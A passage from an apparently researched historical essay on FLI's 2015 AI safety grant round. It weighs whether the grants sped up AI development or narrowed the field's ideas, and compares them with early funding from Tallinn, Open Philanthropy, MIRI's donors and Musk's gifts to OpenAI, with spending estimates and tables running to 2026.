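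The grants were the main effort of this kind for only a short time. OpenAI launched five months after FLI named the first winners, and company safety teams and a well-funded centre at Berkeley followed within a year and a half. If those would have appeared anyway, the grants' main effect was to bring some academics into the field about a year earlier. That could still have been valuable, since the first researchers in a small field train the next ones.

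### Whether respectability was worth having

In the discussion below Cotton-Barratt's post, Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, described AI safety as "preparadigm", an idea the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used for fields whose members have not yet agreed on what counts as good work. Salamon argued that such a field advances faster when researchers have secure funding and can follow their own intuitions, because funders cannot yet reliably judge which approach is right. She thought pressure to be explainable or respectable was less likely to push research in a good direction.

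Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this and did not defend pursuing respectability, but thought that trying to explain work clearly usually improved it. Salamon agreed, and distinguished explaining research well from choosing it because it will be easy to explain.

FLI's grants had some of the features that worried Salamon. It issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Open Philanthropy concluded that true multi-year grants would have made planning and hiring easier, based on feedback from some recipients and Dewey's experience of helping to run the round. Nobody has shown that the one-year structure made the research more cautious.

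A different complaint is that acceptance spread one community's ideas. Campos and Schiff report that Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, two scholars of AI and society, criticized AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff attribute this criticism partly to the influence of the rationalists, a subculture devoted to better reasoning that grew up around MIRI and Yudkowsky's writings. They also note that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential articles, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Open Philanthropy later had many ways to promote its own strategic views because of its money.

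FLI's first round partly answers this question, because its grantees disagreed about fundamentals. One project set out to build simple programs that use formal proofs to decide whether to modify themselves. Kurt Gödel proved that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, so such a program struggles to show that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA argued that the approach depended on unrealistic assumptions and was "not proving much at all". It proposed letting a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keeping those that worked in practice. FLI funded both approaches, but the people it funded were less varied, since half the money went to projects whose leaders had been in Puerto Rico.

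### Whether attention to AI risk sped up AI

The most serious objection is that people who publicised the dangers of AI also encouraged others to build it. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, and faster AI progress overall. Berger did not endorse the claim, but thought effective altruists had given it too little attention.

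DeepMind's case offers some support for this claim. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. But that happened years before FLI existed.

OpenAI is more closely connected to the grants because Musk helped found it in December 2015. Yudkowsky later wrote that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that this outweighed anything else its founders had done. Critics feared a race like the one imagined in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), between a careful developer who tests a system for as long as necessary and a careless one who only wants to finish first. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objected that the organisation's main strategy was to hire top researchers for cutting-edge work and publish the results. Published advances help both developers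 in such a race.

The people overlap here too, since Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI's founding dinner and each later led its safety team. But there is no evidence that the FLI grants caused OpenAI's launch. Musk was publicly worried about AI before the pledge and could pay for both the grants and OpenAI. The grants are partly responsible for what concern about AI led to if they helped spread that concern, but there is little reason to blame them if the field would have grown anyway.

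Nielsen later argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give whoever uses it, even if it never escaped human control. Nielsen also argued that research that makes AI obedient makes it easier to sell, which attracts investment and speeds up development, and that other groups can then adapt the same techniques for systems with fewer restraints.

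Nielsen's main example is the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which Christiano helped develop from the mid-2010s. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race between companies. Nielsen concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made a catastrophe more likely, but hopes to be wrong. Even if Nielsen is right, FLI bears little responsibility, since its grant to Christiano has no known link to the method.

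One commenter on a copy of *ASI existential risk* replied that the alternatives Nielsen prefers, such as stronger institutions and defensive technologies, only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence, if it were possible, could provide a lasting solution. Nielsen doubts this because several groups would build such systems for conflicting purposes unless one came to dominate the others.

When critics accused Open Philanthropy of speeding up AI by funding OpenAI, its defenders answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. According to Campos and Schiff, the available evidence cannot settle this dispute. Some people in the field have acted on the worry anyway. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, closed one of its main programmes partly because it could not tell whether the programme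 had done more good than harm.

Nielsen suggests judging such work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. Most of FLI's grants do fairly well by that standard. They went to universities and nonprofits, and some paid for work on law, weapons control and international agreements. The technical projects are harder to judge, because companies can use published research and hire the people who wrote it.

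## How large the grants were beside other early funding

The 2015 round looks small by present standards, but the whole field was small then. In a February 2017 post on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, Seb Farquhar estimated that total spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016.

Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) from machine superintelligence. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, Farquhar estimated the proportion from its projects. The totals leave out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science that might turn out to help, such as research on verifying that software behaves as intended.

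As far as possible, Farquhar counted money in the year researchers spent it, not the year a funder announced it. The difference matters for FLI's grants because money takes months to get through university bureaucracy. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. Stuart Russell's $342,727 award, for example, counts as $126,809 for 2016, which appears in the data table as $0.13 million.

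### FLI's share of spending in 2016

The data table has 45 entries, of which 36 appear to be FLI money. The sums for 2016, in millions of dollars, are:

| Type of work | All spending | Paid through FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Technical research at companies | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 1.84 | 0.09 |
| Strategy, including the Oxford-Cambridge centre | 1.50 | 0.78 |
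| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Total | 6.56 | 2.37 |

FLI's grants paid for $2.37 million, or 36%, of all AI safety spending in 2016, and for about two-thirds of the growth since 2015. The centre accounts for $0.50 million of the $2.37 million. Another $0.04 million is for the Center for Applied Rationality. The data table doesn't label this as FLI money, but it almost certainly is, since the organisation's whole budget was $920,000 in 2015.

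FLI provided 95% of the funding for academics doing technical work. The only other entry is $0.05 million for Russell's new centre at Berkeley. But the 95% partly reflects what Farquhar counted as AI safety. A Carnegie Mellon project on verifying AI-controlled machines counts because it had an FLI grant, while a similar project with government money would probably have been left out. The figure therefore shows that almost no one else was paying academics for work under the name of AI safety, though others may have been paying for similar work without that name.

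Rounding is a minor problem, because each entry is rounded to the nearest $10,000 and the total of 36 entries could be off by at most $180,000. The sum is also close to the $2.48 million that the public list of awards implies (37% of $6.7 million). Most of the difference comes from grants that Farquhar left out, such as Heather Roff's study of autonomous weapons, and from the centre, which he entered at a third of its award.

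The company figures are much less certain. Farquhar asked around about how much time researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI spent on safety, then "(very) loosely" assumed a cost of $300,000 for each full-time researcher. FLI's share would fall to 29% if the companies spent twice as much as he estimated, and rise to 41% if they spent half as much.

Regranting, in which one organisation passes on another's money, makes it harder to tell whose money this was. Farquhar tried to avoid double counting but wasn't sure it had worked. The FLI column also includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, about 18% of the 2015 awards. Excluding that, Musk's money made up about 30% of the field's spending in 2016.

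The estimate is not independent either, because an FLI grant paid for the research project behind it. Farquhar thanks FLI for the money, and Daniel Dewey and Owen Cotton-Barratt, among others, for comments or help with the data. The copy on the website of AI Impacts, another grantee, titled *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), omits the thanks to FLI. The conflict probably did little harm, since anyone can check the FLI amounts against the published awards, and the guesses are in the other funders' figures.

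### Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's donors

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, funded this kind of work before Musk did. He gave nearly $200,000 to start CSER in 2012, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, and spread donations among 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety. Fortune (2020) reports that he was also a prominent donor to the Future of Humanity Institute and an early backer of OpenAI.

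In December 2017 Tallinn made his largest gift of the period, about $5 million to the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new nonprofit that supports researchers working on existential risks. This was two-thirds as large as all the FLI awards traceable to Musk. The *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that the next month BERI gave the Center for Applied Rationality $800,000 to help it buy a permanent venue, four times what FLI had awarded the center and its summer programme combined. BERI had also given FLI $150,000 in autumn 2017, so FLI was both making and receiving grants within the same small circle of funders.

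MIRI depended far more on its own donors than on FLI. By Farquhar's count, it spent about $1.84 million in 2016, and 5% of that came from the FLI grant. One fundraiser that year brought in $589,248 from 251 people, which was short of its $750,000 goal but more than twice the whole FLI award. A year later, as cryptocurrency prices soared, MIRI passed its highest fundraising target (MIRI 2017). MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Peter Thiel's foundation and an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum among its major donors.

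An older version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists FLI twelfth among recent donors, with a lifetime total of $250,252, almost all from the 2015 grant. Tallinn had given $1,085,447 and Open Philanthropy $14.8 million. FLI's money therefore mattered much less to MIRI, which already had supporters, than to university researchers, who had no other funder for this kind of work.

### Whether the round brought in Open Philanthropy

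Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder than FLI. Its 2016 grants listed in *Timeline of AI safety* total about $6.6 million, roughly the size of FLI's 2015 round. About $5.6 million of that went to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and at least $10 million to others, including $3.75 million to MIRI, $2.4 million to a machine-learning institute in Montreal and $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute.

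The dates don't suggest that the FLI round drew Open Philanthropy into the field, which would have been the round's most valuable result by far. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in a March 2015 update, the month first-stage applications to FLI closed, so nothing the round produced could have prompted the decision. The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's pledge, both in January, might have. But GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* mentions Musk's $10 million in answer to the question of who else was working on the problem, and a funder that looks for neglected causes could take a gift of that size as a reason to stay out.

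The FLI round probably influenced how Open Philanthropy gave its money more than whether it did. Open Philanthropy's staff had seen the selection from the inside, and Dewey joined them in 2015. About $6.1 million of the $6.6 million Open Philanthropy awarded in 2016 went to Russell's centre, MIRI and AI Impacts, all of which had links to the FLI round. But Russell and MIRI were well known before 2015, and a new funder would have found them without FLI's help. The earlier round most likely just gave Open Philanthropy some practice.

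### What Musk gave OpenAI

Musk gave far more to OpenAI than to FLI. He donated about $38 million, according to a federal court's ruling in his lawsuit against the company (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). This included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Some of the money went through donor-advised funds, which FLI had also planned to use for his earlier gift.

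Fortune (2025) put Musk's total contribution to OpenAI at around $45 million, and Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million. When OpenAI launched, it said he had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he testified in April 2026 that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms". The court dismissed his claims the next month because he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

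The $38 million is about five times the total FLI awards traceable to Musk, but little of it can have gone to safety research at first. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $450,000 on safety in 2016, less than a tenth of one of Musk's quarterly payments.

Many of the period's main gifts and awards, shown below, covered several years, so they can't be compared directly with Farquhar's annual totals.

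| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Tallinn | CSER | Nearly $0.2 million |
| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | 37 projects | $6.7 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Other grants | $1.0 million |
| 2016–2020 | Musk | OpenAI | $38 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
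| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Other grants | At least $10 million |
| 2017 | Tallinn | BERI's grants programme | About $5 million |
| 2018 | Musk, through FLI | Ten projects | $2.0 million |

### The funding gap feared for 2018

Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the academic grants supporting FLI's grantees and the Future of Humanity Institute were due to end. The hope was that FLI's next round of grants would arrive in time to fund researchers between projects. In February 2017, Farquhar understood that FLI had just announced this round, but FLI didn't open the competition until that December, according to Kumar (2018) in *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*.

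The field as a whole avoided the drop in funding expected when the grants ended. The Future of Humanity Institute had received $2 million from Open Philanthropy by March 2017, and MIRI's $3.75 million was spread over three years. Tallinn's $5 million reached BERI just before the expected drop. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also began annual fellowships in AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools smaller donors' money, started making grants more regularly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to a single new centre in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

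The academics whom FLI had funded in 2015 were less secure. The second round's $2 million was nearly as much as Farquhar had expected them to spend after 2017, but almost all of it went to other people. Some of the first grantees, especially Russell, had found other money, but no public record shows how many of the rest stopped working on AI safety when their grants ran out. Farquhar had advised donors not to pass up urgent opportunities to cover the gap, since other funders might appear. Other funders did appear, but they mostly backed large centres and established groups, which did little to help professors with one student and a $100,000 grant.

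### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Excluding company spending, the FLI grants made up nearly half of Farquhar's total for 2016. In 2024, FLI gave about $5 million, less than 5% of the $111.2 million in a tally of the main funders' grants. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million. The 2024 tally also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Even that tally may be too low. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he funded $51 million of grants that year across all causes. The tally includes only $13.2 million of AI safety grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which took over from BERI in distributing Tallinn's money. Some of the difference presumably went to other causes, and some may have reached AI safety by routes the tally missed.

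Figures for 2025 are patchier. Longterm Wiki, which compiles its summaries automatically, puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round at $34.3 million, 86% of it for AI safety. If that is right, that one round gave AI safety about $29.5 million, more than four times what FLI awarded in 2015.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round draws on both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, so anyone adding up that year's spending will have the same trouble with regranting that Farquhar had. The fund's listed grants include $338,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, almost exactly the size of Russell's 2015 grant.
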